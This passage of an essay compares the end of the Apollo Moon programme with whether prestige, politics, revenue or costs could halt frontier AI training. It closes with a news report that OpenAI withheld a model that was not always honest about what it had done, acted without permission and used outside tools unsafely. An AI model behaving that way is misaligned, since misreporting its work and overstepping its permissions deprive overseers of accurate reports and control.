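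Buran also shows why the Soviet decision was not wholly separate from the American one. By 1974 the Americans had stopped flying to the Moon and were building the Shuttle. Keldysh argued that going to Mars would first require a reusable vehicle and a large space station, which was close to NASA's thinking, and Soviet leaders had begun to see the Shuttle as a military threat. Glushko wanted a permanent base on the Moon, but the government soon redirected him to copying the Shuttle, a project that became Buran. Nixon's decisions therefore probably influenced the Soviet one, which makes the Soviet case weaker as independent evidence for any cause the two countries shared. But this influence supports the view that each government's interest in the Moon depended on what the other was doing there.

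### Two presidents without a rival

Two presidents publicly backed plans to return to the Moon that never received a decade of funding. George H. W. Bush proposed the first, which also included a flight to Mars, on 20 July 1989, the twentieth anniversary of the first landing. NASA estimated that it would cost roughly $500 billion over two or three decades, and Congress refused nearly all the money he requested for it. His son, George W. Bush, announced the second in January 2004. Congress gave NASA the full $16.2 billion he requested for the agency's next budget and endorsed the plan in a 2005 law, but NASA's expected funding for later years shrank, and President Obama moved to cancel the programme in 2010.

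The 2004 plan already included retiring the Shuttle and leaving the space station, but the Augustine committee found that a landing would also need a larger budget. The binding constraint, meaning the one that had to be loosened to make a landing possible, was the total that presidents and Congress were willing to spend.

That doesn't explain why they were unwilling. The reason may be that neither plan had a rival to beat. The Soviet Union was close to collapse in 1989. China had flown its first astronaut three months before the 2004 announcement, but had not said that it would land anyone on the Moon. Two cases can't settle this, and the elder Bush was also under pressure to cut a large deficit. But the plans evidently didn't fail for lack of presidential enthusiasm, so indifferent presidents don't explain the length of the gap.

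### China's plan for 2030

The United States now has a rival in China, which has said since 2023 that it intends to land two astronauts on the Moon by 2030. China plans to use two Long March 10 rockets for each landing, according to *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* (Fan and Li, 2026). The first will send a lander called Lanyue to lunar orbit, and the second will follow with a crew of three in a capsule called Mengzhou. Two of the crew will move to the lander and go down to the surface.

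Most of this equipment has not flown in its final form. A prototype of the Long March 10 carried Mengzhou on a test of the spacecraft's escape system in February 2026, and a related rocket, the Long March 10B, put a satellite into orbit in July. On 24 November the space agency's spokesperson said that a smaller version of the Long March 10 would soon go through joint exercises with Mengzhou at the launch site on Hainan island, and that a test flight of the Long March 10 would follow, according to Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026). People's Daily Online's *From Earth orbit to deep space* (2026) reports that builders are still working on the launch site.

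Marcia Smith (2026), in *China Plans “Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous” to Land Taikonauts on Moon*, reports three more steps in the schedule from a slide shown at a Beijing conference. Mengzhou is to fly in Earth orbit in 2027, Lanyue is to land without a crew in 2028, and both are to rehearse the whole mission in 2029, again without a crew. Chinese sources variously say the crewed landing will happen "by" or "before" 2030. With a full rehearsal planned for 2029, a landing in 2030 looks more likely than an earlier one.

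NASA aims to land a crew on the Moon in 2028, about two years before China's target. NASA's target was 2024 under the first Trump administration, so it has already slipped by four years. China's programme has delays too. According to *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026), China called off the launch of Chang'e-7, a robotic mission to the Moon's south pole, hours before lift-off in late August and postponed it until 2027 at the earliest. If NASA's date slips by another four years and China keeps to its schedule, China will land people on the Moon before NASA returns.

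### What Artemis is for

Isaacman, who runs NASA, talks about the contest much as Webb and Johnson did in 1961. He said in September that if the United States came second in the race to land astronauts, "the impact is felt around the world". Chang'e-7 was heading for Shackleton crater, one of a small number of sites that may suit a base, and he also worried that a Chinese lander there might have denied others access.

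Isaacman has named other aims as well. In a speech on 23 October he promised more frequent landings and an outpost that might one day grow into a city, and said Artemis would not be "a repeat of flags and footprints", according to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in 'New Space Race'*. A December 2025 executive order made a crewed landing in 2028 a priority for NASA, Scientific American reports, and the administration also wants a base. But Isaacman gave only one reason why the government was letting him reorganise the programme. "The latitude to execute on our strategy is based on China," he said, adding that very little of the past year's progress would have been possible without the competition.

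Like Webb in 1962, Isaacman heads the agency that benefits from the race, so he has an interest in it. His claim also covers only the past year. China's landing plan doesn't explain the start of Artemis well, because President Trump signed the directive that made the Moon NASA's main goal in December 2017, more than five years before China announced its target. The directive called for working with companies and other countries, and named no rival. But officials could anticipate China's ambitions, and when Vice President Mike Pence set the 2024 deadline in March 2019, he was already describing a space race with China.

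MacDonald's idea of a costly signal explains why prestige could justify a return even though the United States won the first race. Apollo 11 showed what the United States could do in 1969, when few of today's engineers and officials had begun their careers, so foreign governments learn little from it about what the country can do now. A landing in 2028 would give them information that a seventh landing in 1973 would not have, and a first Chinese landing would reveal a great deal about China. By the same reasoning, the value of a landing as a signal should fall again after each country has landed once or twice.

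### A third of Apollo's money

The US government is spending far less on Artemis than it did on Apollo, which suggests that rivalry with China is a weaker motive than rivalry with the Soviet Union was. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to the first landing. He expects Artemis to have cost roughly $105 billion between the 2017 directive and a landing in 2028.

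Starting the count in 2017 leaves out what NASA had already spent on Orion and the Space Launch System, so the full cost of the return is higher. Dreier also says that NASA has spent an average of about $6 billion a year on Artemis, which over eleven years would total only $66 billion. The larger figure therefore implies either that spending will rise steeply before the landing or that more spending is being counted as part of Artemis. Neither point closes the gap with Apollo.

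Apollo and Artemis differ even more in the pattern of their spending than in the total. Apollo's funding grew tenfold in its first few years and peaked at about $42 billion a year, which let NASA work on many engineering problems at once. Artemis received about the same amount each year, whatever difficulties it ran into. Dreier compares it to "a casual stroll turned into a jog". NASA's workforce more than tripled between 1960 and 1964, to nearly 35,000 civil servants. About one in five of the agency's employees left in 2025, and some 14,000 remain.

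At that level of funding, Artemis did not need the priority that Kennedy gave Apollo. It could survive under Nixon's principle that space must compete with everything else for money, because it was a mid-sized programme that Congress was used to funding. That helps to explain why Artemis lasted when the plans of 1989 and 2004 did not, and why it took so long. The funding also suggests that the race with China has so far changed the programme's speed more than the amount the country will pay, since the White House wants to land first but has also proposed cutting NASA's whole budget by almost a quarter.

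### Landers, suppliers and cheaper launch

The hardware for Artemis II, which flew in April 2026, came from the older kind of space programme, in which NASA designs the vehicle and pays its contractors' costs. The mission carried no lander and flew on the Space Launch System, whose cost per flight is among the highest of any rocket, so commercial landers and cheap rockets did not make the flight possible.

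Surviving suppliers are a more plausible explanation for the return. NASA could build the Space Launch System from the Shuttle's engines, boosters and factory because Americans kept flying to low Earth orbit after 1972. No company had built a crewed lunar lander since the early 1970s, and NASA still lacks one. The comparison is imperfect because NASA also began paying for a lander more than ten years after it started on Orion. But it is consistent with the idea that forty years of the Shuttle and the space station used the money for a return while preserving some of the capability needed to make it.

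The landing will depend on SpaceX and Blue Origin, which NASA hired in 2021 and 2023 to build landers at fixed prices, so the companies bear most of any cost overrun. The Augustine committee's plans had failed because NASA could not afford to develop a lander while it was building a rocket. Private money and fixed prices, which were not available on this scale under either President Bush, have made a lander affordable within an ordinary NASA budget.

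It is not yet clear whether buying crewed landers from companies will work. Delays to Starship have made SpaceX's prospects less certain. An explosion on the pad has grounded New Glenn, the rocket that launches Blue Origin's landers, and delayed the company's first cargo lander to 2027. NASA will not choose between the two companies' landers until tests show which is ready, according to CBS News. NASA also buys cheap robotic landers from companies, with mixed results. Four have flown and one fully succeeded. NASA expected to launch four more in 2026, but none had left by late October.

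### The explanations side by side

The table compares the six explanations with the decisions of 1968 to 1972, the gap that followed, the Soviet decision of 1974 and the flight of April 2026. "Fits" means that an explanation is consistent with the evidence and helps account for it, though it may not have been enough alone.

| Explanation | The ending | The long gap | The Soviet case | The return |
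|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige satisfied | Fits: Nixon lost interest after two landings, before NASA cancelled any | Fits: no rival reached the Moon, so staying away cost little | Fits: leaders expected mainly political gains, and the Americans had taken the largest | Cannot tell: China has sped up the landing plans, but the rocket and capsule came first |
| Public priorities | Fits: low support counted once Nixon made NASA compete for money | Fits: every later plan had to compete in the same way | Does not fit: the programme was secret, and missiles were the competitor | Does not fit: few Americans called the Moon a priority |
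| Launch and mission cost | Does not fit: NASA already had rockets for the last two landings it cancelled | Fits: going back meant paying for a new rocket and lander | Cannot tell: money was short, but the N1 never worked | Does not fit: Artemis II flew on a very expensive rocket |
| No economic return | Does not fit: there was none in 1961 either | Fits: no private funder took over | Fits: Keldysh could name no scientific use that justified the N1 | Does not fit: there is still none |
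| Risk aversion | Fits: Apollo 13 helped to shorten the programme, though only after the first cuts | Does not fit: presidents proposed riskier missions after both Shuttle losses | Does not fit: work on the N1 continued after four deaths | Does not fit: NASA delayed the flight for safety and showed no new boldness |
| Lock-in | Does not fit: Nixon approved the Shuttle after the cancellations | Fits: the Shuttle and station absorbed the budget until 2011 | Does not fit: there was no Shuttle to pay for, and the N1's defenders lost | Fits: the Shuttle's suppliers and their supporters in Congress kept a Moon rocket alive |

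Prestige is the only explanation that fits the first three columns, and it does so only when combined with the lack of an economic or scientific reason strong enough to replace it. That lack mattered only once prestige had weakened.

The other causes also had an effect only in combination. Low public support mattered only once presidents stopped overriding it, and the danger to crews mattered only once officials saw little value in another landing. The price of a new rocket and lander and lock-in to the Shuttle and the station kept crews from going beyond low Earth orbit only because presidents and Congress chose not to raise the budget.

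The return also depended on several causes. Congress had been paying for a large rocket since 2010, in large part to keep jobs and skills, but for years the rocket had no settled destination. Trump's directive made the Moon its destination when much of the cost of getting there was already committed. Competition with China then made it easier to find support for going faster. Artemis II would probably have flown without that competition. But if Congress had given up on the rocket in 2010, NASA would have had nothing to send a crew on when China announced its plan in 2023, and the first flight would most likely still be years away.

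## Could prestige, politics or poor returns stop frontier AI?

Apollo stopped after NASA had reached its goal, so it can show what may follow a success. It is little help in judging whether AI companies will reach their goals, because that depends on unrelated technical problems.

Apollo is also a single case, and people tend to choose it because it is famous. It shows that a country can abandon a technology that works, but not how often this happens. By contrast, the United States kept building nuclear weapons after the first one worked in 1945, and companies kept launching satellites because customers paid for them. Apollo had a single funder, which paid mainly for prestige, and it had no income. Frontier AI is more likely to stop in the same way if it shares those conditions.

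### What a long gap in AI would look like

Astronauts kept flying during the long gap, but only to low Earth orbit. The AI equivalent would be companies continuing to sell existing models, making them cheaper and building them into more products, while nobody trained much more capable ones. For example, the best model of 2028 might still be about the best in 2038, but cost a hundredth as much to run and be used in nearly every office. Frontier AI development would have stopped even though the AI industry was thriving.

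In a long gap, better models are possible, but nobody will pay for them or governments forbid them. A slowdown would not count. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". A plateau, in which companies kept paying for larger models that turned out no better, would not count either. It would be a technical failure, more like the failure of the Soviet N1 rocket than the end of Apollo.

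Such a gap would probably be harder to sustain in AI than in space. Thirty years of Shuttle flights brought astronauts no closer to the Moon, but a company that learns to run its model on half as many computers can use the other half to train a better one.

### Earlier comparisons with Apollo

Journalists mostly compare AI with Apollo to show how expensive AI is. TechRadar, citing Reuters, puts investment in AI since 2013 at nearly $1.6 trillion, more than five times what Apollo cost. That comparison doesn't show how long people will keep paying for AI.

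In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks likened human-level intelligence to the Moon and current AI methods to aeroplanes. Aeroplanes changed the world, but no amount of improvement would have got them to the Moon, which needed rockets. AI has advanced much faster since he wrote than this analogy would suggest. Brooks was also asking whether anyone would reach the goal, not what people would do afterwards, which is the question the end of Apollo raises.

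In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas used Apollo as a measure of what a government will spend on a technology it thinks vital. They calculated that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4 per cent of US GDP at their peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. They thought an AI project on something like that scale would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". Six years later, Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion in a year on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI.

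In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks people who want the United States to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking) what they would do after winning. His question comes closest to the one Apollo raises, though his example is the Manhattan Project. He thinks the United States probably would win, because it may be the only side racing. But he expects a victory to show other countries that AGI is possible and prompt them to start their own programmes, which could copy or steal much of the work. The winner might then have a lead of a year or two, which it could use to sabotage Chinese AI, press for an international ban, sell China access, or simply enjoy the economic growth. He challenges those who favour a race to say which they would choose and why they believe a government would do it.

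The Soviet Union eventually gave up after the United States landed on the Moon first with Apollo 11. If Gwern is right, an American AGI would have the opposite effect and make other countries try harder.

### Prestige and rivalry

The prestige explanation would apply to AI only if funders were paying for frontier models mainly to impress others by beating a rival. There would also need to be a recognisable finish line and little reason to continue after crossing it.

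The White House wrote of "American AI dominance" and "global supremacy" in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report. The president's economists had already used the first phrase in January, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). But a country can want to dominate AI for reasons other than prestige. Unlike a Moon landing, better AI could bring income, weapons and scientific discoveries whether or not it impressed other countries.

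The United States could stop going to the Moon and still have been the first to land there, whereas a lead in AI disappears if a competitor catches up. Coming second is also worth much more in AI than in the Moon race, because the second country to build a model that can design new medicines would still get the medicines.

China is spending far less on AI than the United States. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* calls the boom "an almost uniquely American phenomenon" and reports that Chinese investment in software and information technology grew by only about 20 per cent in a year, from a much lower base. But a government can race without a visible opponent, as Kennedy did in 1962. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on arms races that began by mistake, gives two earlier examples. American scientists worked on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, but Germany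 decided against a full programme in June 1942. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but in 1961 they found it had four.

The first example also shows that a project can continue after its original rival is defeated. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the bomb that July. This is imperfect evidence, because the United States was still at war with Japan.

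Companies have rivals too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the document that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. He reports that the company expects to lose to its competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI. That is a fear of losing customers rather than a wish for glory. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of technology companies' spending, also counted how often executives mentioned superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) when they reported their results in October. The count was zero at Amazon and Google. Executives may have grander private motives, but they evidently think shareholders want sales.

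AGI would also make a poor finish line, because experts disagree about what would count as AGI, whereas hundreds of millions of people watched Apollo 11 land. Some in the industry already seem to be looking past it. On 11 November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noticed a burst of publicity from OpenAI about recursive self-improvement (RSI) and commented, "I think it's their new AGI" (Willison, 2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* makes the same comparison and quotes several people who doubt that RSI is close, including Matthew Barnett, who points to shortages of data and computing power. If companies replace each goal as they approach it, there will be no clear point at which the work is finished.

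A supporter of the prestige explanation could answer that a president might declare that America had won the AI race. Nixon lost interest after two Moon landings, although NASA had plenty of further goals. The White House could lose interest in AI in the same way, and the companies would lose a powerful ally. But they would keep their customers and investors, so this could not stop frontier AI on its own. It could matter indirectly, because a government that no longer cared about beating China would have less reason to resist public demands for restrictions.

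### Public opinion and the law

Congress had to vote money for Apollo every year, so indifference alone could end the Moon flights. Companies and private investors provide most of the money for AI, so the kind of political indifference that ended Apollo would let frontier AI continue.

Public enthusiasm therefore matters less for AI than it did for Apollo. Whether people want restrictions, and how strongly, matters more. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development.

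Those polls are more than a year old, and AI has changed a lot since. Support for slower AI might also fall if pollsters mentioned China, as support for Apollo's Moon flights did when they mentioned the price. Voters who want slower AI may still choose a candidate because of taxes or rents.

Public opinion could lead to laws that require a licence for large training runs, limit their size or restrict the building of data centres. So far the US government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House is considering making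 the accord binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Even a binding accord would not stop frontier AI, because a company could pass every audit and still train larger models.

The more restrictive proposals have come from the industry itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers had backed his first call for a slower pace, while policymakers in different countries struggled to agree. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

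Companies have a commercial reason to prefer a law to acting alone, since a law would slow their competitors too. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's share document to mean that Anthropic will not pace itself unless the rest of the industry does, except by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

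Rivalry with China therefore protects frontier AI from public opinion, much as rivalry with the Soviet Union allowed Kennedy to ignore the polls. This protection is not permanent. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips, and he praises the White House for taking steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If the two governments trusted each other enough to limit training together, the main argument against a halt would be much weaker.

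A legal halt would require most of the countries able to train frontier models to ban such training for years, or one country to do so alone if it were far enough ahead. Since most of the investment is American, a strict US law might hold back the frontier until Chinese companies caught up. Neither kind of ban looks likely soon. But a law can change faster than a rocket programme, and a ban, once in place, could last through inertia, as the halt in Moon flights did.

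### Revenue and spending

The clearest difference between frontier AI and Apollo is that frontier AI has paying customers. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). That figure is a misleading guide to the business. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, explains that most of the $80 billion loss in the first half of the year came from notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes rose in value with Anthropic, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss although no money leaves the company. Without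 that and some other items, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.6 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. One of the other items was pay in shares, which does cost shareholders something. Still, companies normally deduct research costs before calculating operating profit, so Anthropic seems to have covered its training costs from sales, which Apollo never did.

Anthropic's computing costs also fell relative to its sales. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned about $2.08. Revenue growth then slowed to 45 per cent over the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing for Anthropic, though he thinks growth has probably picked up again. Even 45 per cent a quarter would multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year.

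The companies that build most of the data centres are in a less comfortable position. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts that at nearly three times the level of two years ago. Over the twelve months to September, the four had $62 billion left after such spending, 70 per cent less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they brought in.

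A rough calculation shows how much they need to earn. Google says that about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If the same is true of all four, about $475 billion of the $730 billion they are spending in 2026 will have to pay for itself by about 2032, which takes $79 billion a year on top of running costs, before any profit. If they spent the same amount every year, by the sixth year their equipment would have to earn about $475 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's sales are about $67 billion a year.

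The calculation shows that AI revenue must keep growing quickly for years to justify spending at this rate, and Fitzgerald expects the spending to reach about $1 trillion in 2027. It does not show that these companies will lose money, because Anthropic is only one customer and they also use the equipment for their own products and ordinary cloud computing.

The spending is already a far larger share of the economy than Apollo's was. The table's figures for telecommunications, housing and cloud companies come from Slok (2026), *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*. The figure for 2026 comes from an opinion column in The Washington Times (2026) and includes a fifth company, Oracle.

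| Spending | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Peak year | 0.4% |
| Telephone and internet networks | 2000 | 1.2% |
| Largest cloud companies | 2025 | 1.4% |
| Five largest AI investors | 2026 | 2.5% |
| Largest cloud companies | 2027 to 2029, forecast | About 3% a year |
| Housing | 2005 | 6.6% |

The comparison with Apollo somewhat exaggerates the difference. The companies build some of their data centres abroad, and Amazon's total includes spending outside its cloud business. The research group Epoch AI uses a narrower measure that covers servers, data-centre buildings and networking equipment in the United States. Most importantly, companies use much of this equipment to run existing models for customers, so spending could stay high even during a long gap in frontier development.

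### Two readings of the boom

Optimists can point to existing customers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft both reported strong cloud growth in October as demand for AI surged (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Amazon's management believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers that paid it more than $100,000 a year, compared with 950 in September 2025. On this reading, cash flow is low because the companies are building ahead of demand, and it will recover once the data centres are full.

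Sceptics can reply that the demand for telephone and internet networks was real too. Investment in them reached 1.2 per cent of GDP in 2000 and then collapsed, which helped to cause a mild recession. Internet traffic kept growing, but the companies had built too much too soon. Much of today's spending also depends on promises. The European Central Bank estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of commitments off their balance sheets in the second quarter of 2026. It noted parallels with earlier bubbles without concluding that AI was one. Some of the money invested in AI companies also returns to the investors as revenue. Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia are among the firms that planned to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic will spend much of its money on computing that such firms supply.

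The optimists have the stronger case on present sales, which have grown far faster than anything Apollo's supporters could have hoped for. But the sceptics are right that companies are making commitments based on sales they have not yet made. Both sides could be right, because the AI industry could crash in 2028 and still be very profitable in 2035.

### How a shortfall would affect training

A fall in revenue would affect the next model before it affected the current one. Suppose a new model costs $20 billion to train and will bring in $30 billion more than it costs to run. A company will train it. But if customers are happy with the old model, the new one might bring in only $12 billion above its running costs, and no investor will pay for it. The company has already paid to train the old model, so it will keep selling that model for as long as customers cover the running costs. If every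 company were in this position, there would be a long gap before the next new model.

Competition makes this outcome less likely. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's weak third quarter partly on a period when its models compared less well with competitors' than before. If customers switch that readily, a company that stops training new models will soon lose the sales that made stopping attractive. Several companies might all be better off if none of them trained a new model, but each has reason to train one anyway. NASA had no such competitor after 1969. The pressure to keep training would ease if losses drove out all but one or two companies, or if a law restricted all of them at once.

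Existing commitments also discourage companies from stopping for a while. Anthropic has promised to spend about $901 billion on computing and infrastructure, of which about $71 billion falls due within a year. In October it had $630 billion in contracts, about 70 per cent of which it could not cancel. Once a company has to pay for the computers anyway, using them to train a model costs little extra unless it could otherwise rent them out or use them to serve customers. NASA cancelled two landings even though it had already paid for the rockets, but its leaders no longer valued what those flights could achieve, whereas a company can sell a better model.

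Investors would need some time to force a halt. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand in October, according to Mowshowitz, and its share sale in November raised roughly another $79 billion for the company before fees. The total is almost three times what it must pay for computing in the coming year. Shareholders also can't simply vote to stop training. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of the directors.

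However, investors can refuse to provide more money, which would matter most for the largest training runs. Kelvin Wong, a market analyst quoted by Xinhua, thinks a sustained fall in Anthropic's share price could make investors reconsider the value of AI companies. Companies would then probably delay their most expensive runs and use the computers to serve paying customers instead. Weaker companies might close or sell their data centres cheaply. This second-hand computing would make training cheaper for the companies that survived, much as the networks left over from 2000 gave later internet companies cheap capacity.

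A crash could therefore delay much more capable models by a few years without ending the effort to build them. For the delay to become a long gap, customers would also have to stop paying extra for better models, even after training had become cheaper. Judging by Anthropic's sales, customers were still paying extra in 2026, but each new model in that period could do things the previous one couldn't. If future models improved in ways that few customers noticed, the revenue from a new model could fall well short of the cost of training it.

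## Could costs, accidents or lock-in stop frontier AI?

Whether a new model pays for itself depends on both its training cost and what customers will pay for it. Using AI of a given quality costs far less than building something better, just as another Apollo landing cost far less than a new Moon programme. The cost of using AI of a given quality is also falling, while the cost of building better AI is rising.

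### Cheaper to use, dearer to train

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. In the Shuttle era, by contrast, the average cost of launching a kilogram barely changed for two decades.

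Roodman and Bye acknowledge that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in real work. A reader, Nils Lehr, commented that part of the fall in prices may come from investors subsidising users, in which case the cost of the technology itself has fallen more slowly. The price of reaching a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

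Customers who always want the best model have faced rising prices. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a fixed level of capability was falling five- to tenfold a year while the price of running frontier models was rising three- to eighteenfold.

Training costs are rising too. Since 2020 companies have increased the computing power they use to train frontier language models about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year as the year before, which implies that costs rise a little over threefold a year (five divided by 1.5), close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.5.

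Companies seldom publish what their models cost to train, so the cost of the most expensive one is uncertain. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which put the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. That is only about a doubling each year. Growth may have slowed, but the estimates may also miss the newest models, because Epoch AI has had little data on the leading companies' training runs since early 2025.

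The difference between doubling and a 3.5-fold rise becomes large within a few years. This table assumes that the largest run cost $400 million in 2026.

| Year | If the cost doubles every year | If it rises 3.5-fold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 2028 | $1.6 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 2030 | $6.4 billion | $60 billion |
| 2032 | $26 billion | $735 billion |

The last figure is about what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend on all their buildings and equipment in 2026. No company could spend that much on one model in 2032 unless AI had made the economy far richer by then, though several could probably afford $26 billion.

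Rising costs would reduce the number of competitors well before they stopped everyone. An earlier study by Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Competition is one of the main reasons companies keep training new models, so rising costs could make a halt easier without causing one.

### Chips, power and data

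Companies also need enough chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If the supply of new chips grows only 2.5-fold each year, training can keep using five times as much computing power each year only by taking a larger share of them. For now there is room to do that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But if Anthropic and OpenAI together held a fifth of it and quadrupled their computing power every year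 while the world's total tripled, they would hold about four fifths within five years.

After that they could grow only as fast as the whole chip industry. To keep quadrupling, they would need the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

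Electricity is a problem of supply more than price. Energy made up only 2 to 6 per cent of development costs in Epoch AI's earlier study, but a large training run needs a lot of power, much of it in one place. EPRI, an American power-industry research institute, and Epoch AI forecast that by 2030 one leading run could need more than 4 gigawatts and all American AI capacity could exceed 50 gigawatts, according to Modern Power Systems. A single run would therefore take less than a tenth of that capacity.

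But larger sites take longer to build. According to Epoch AI, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, which needs about 300 megawatts, in 122 days, while Meta's planned site of more than 1.5 gigawatts was likely to take four or five years. Companies have also increased the computation in each training run by training for longer, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months per run around 2027.

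Training data once looked like the nearest limit. Fortune (2024) reported a warning from researchers at Epoch AI that developers could exhaust the supply of public text within two to eight years. Companies have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This requires tasks and a way to check the results more than it requires new text. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with the major gains of the preceding months.

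All of these limits would slow frontier AI development rather than stop it. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing by about 50% a year, a company that can no longer raise its training budget can still train with five times as much computing power after four years. That increase used to take one year. Better software would add to the gain. Epoch AI likewise argues that a chip shortage would slow progress, and sees no reason to expect progress to hit a wall.

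The cost explanation is more plausible if customers compete with training for the same computers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. If that continued, every hour of computer time a company spent on training would be an hour it could have sold to customers. The company might then use nearly all its computers to run existing models, which could keep getting cheaper to use while nobody trained a much better one.

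Companies show no sign of doing this yet. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, although this covers serving customers as well as training. Lenders have been willing to fund expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) counts almost $50 billion of debt financing a building programme that Anthropic announced when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year.

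A halt caused by cost would also tend to be temporary. Ending the Moon flights made the next landing more expensive, but if companies stopped training frontier models, the next model would become cheaper to train, because chipmakers would keep improving their chips for everyone using existing models. At the present rate of improvement, a training run that cost $10 billion in 2028 would cost about $1.4 billion in 2033, and many more companies could pay for it.

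### Models held back in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained to the Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

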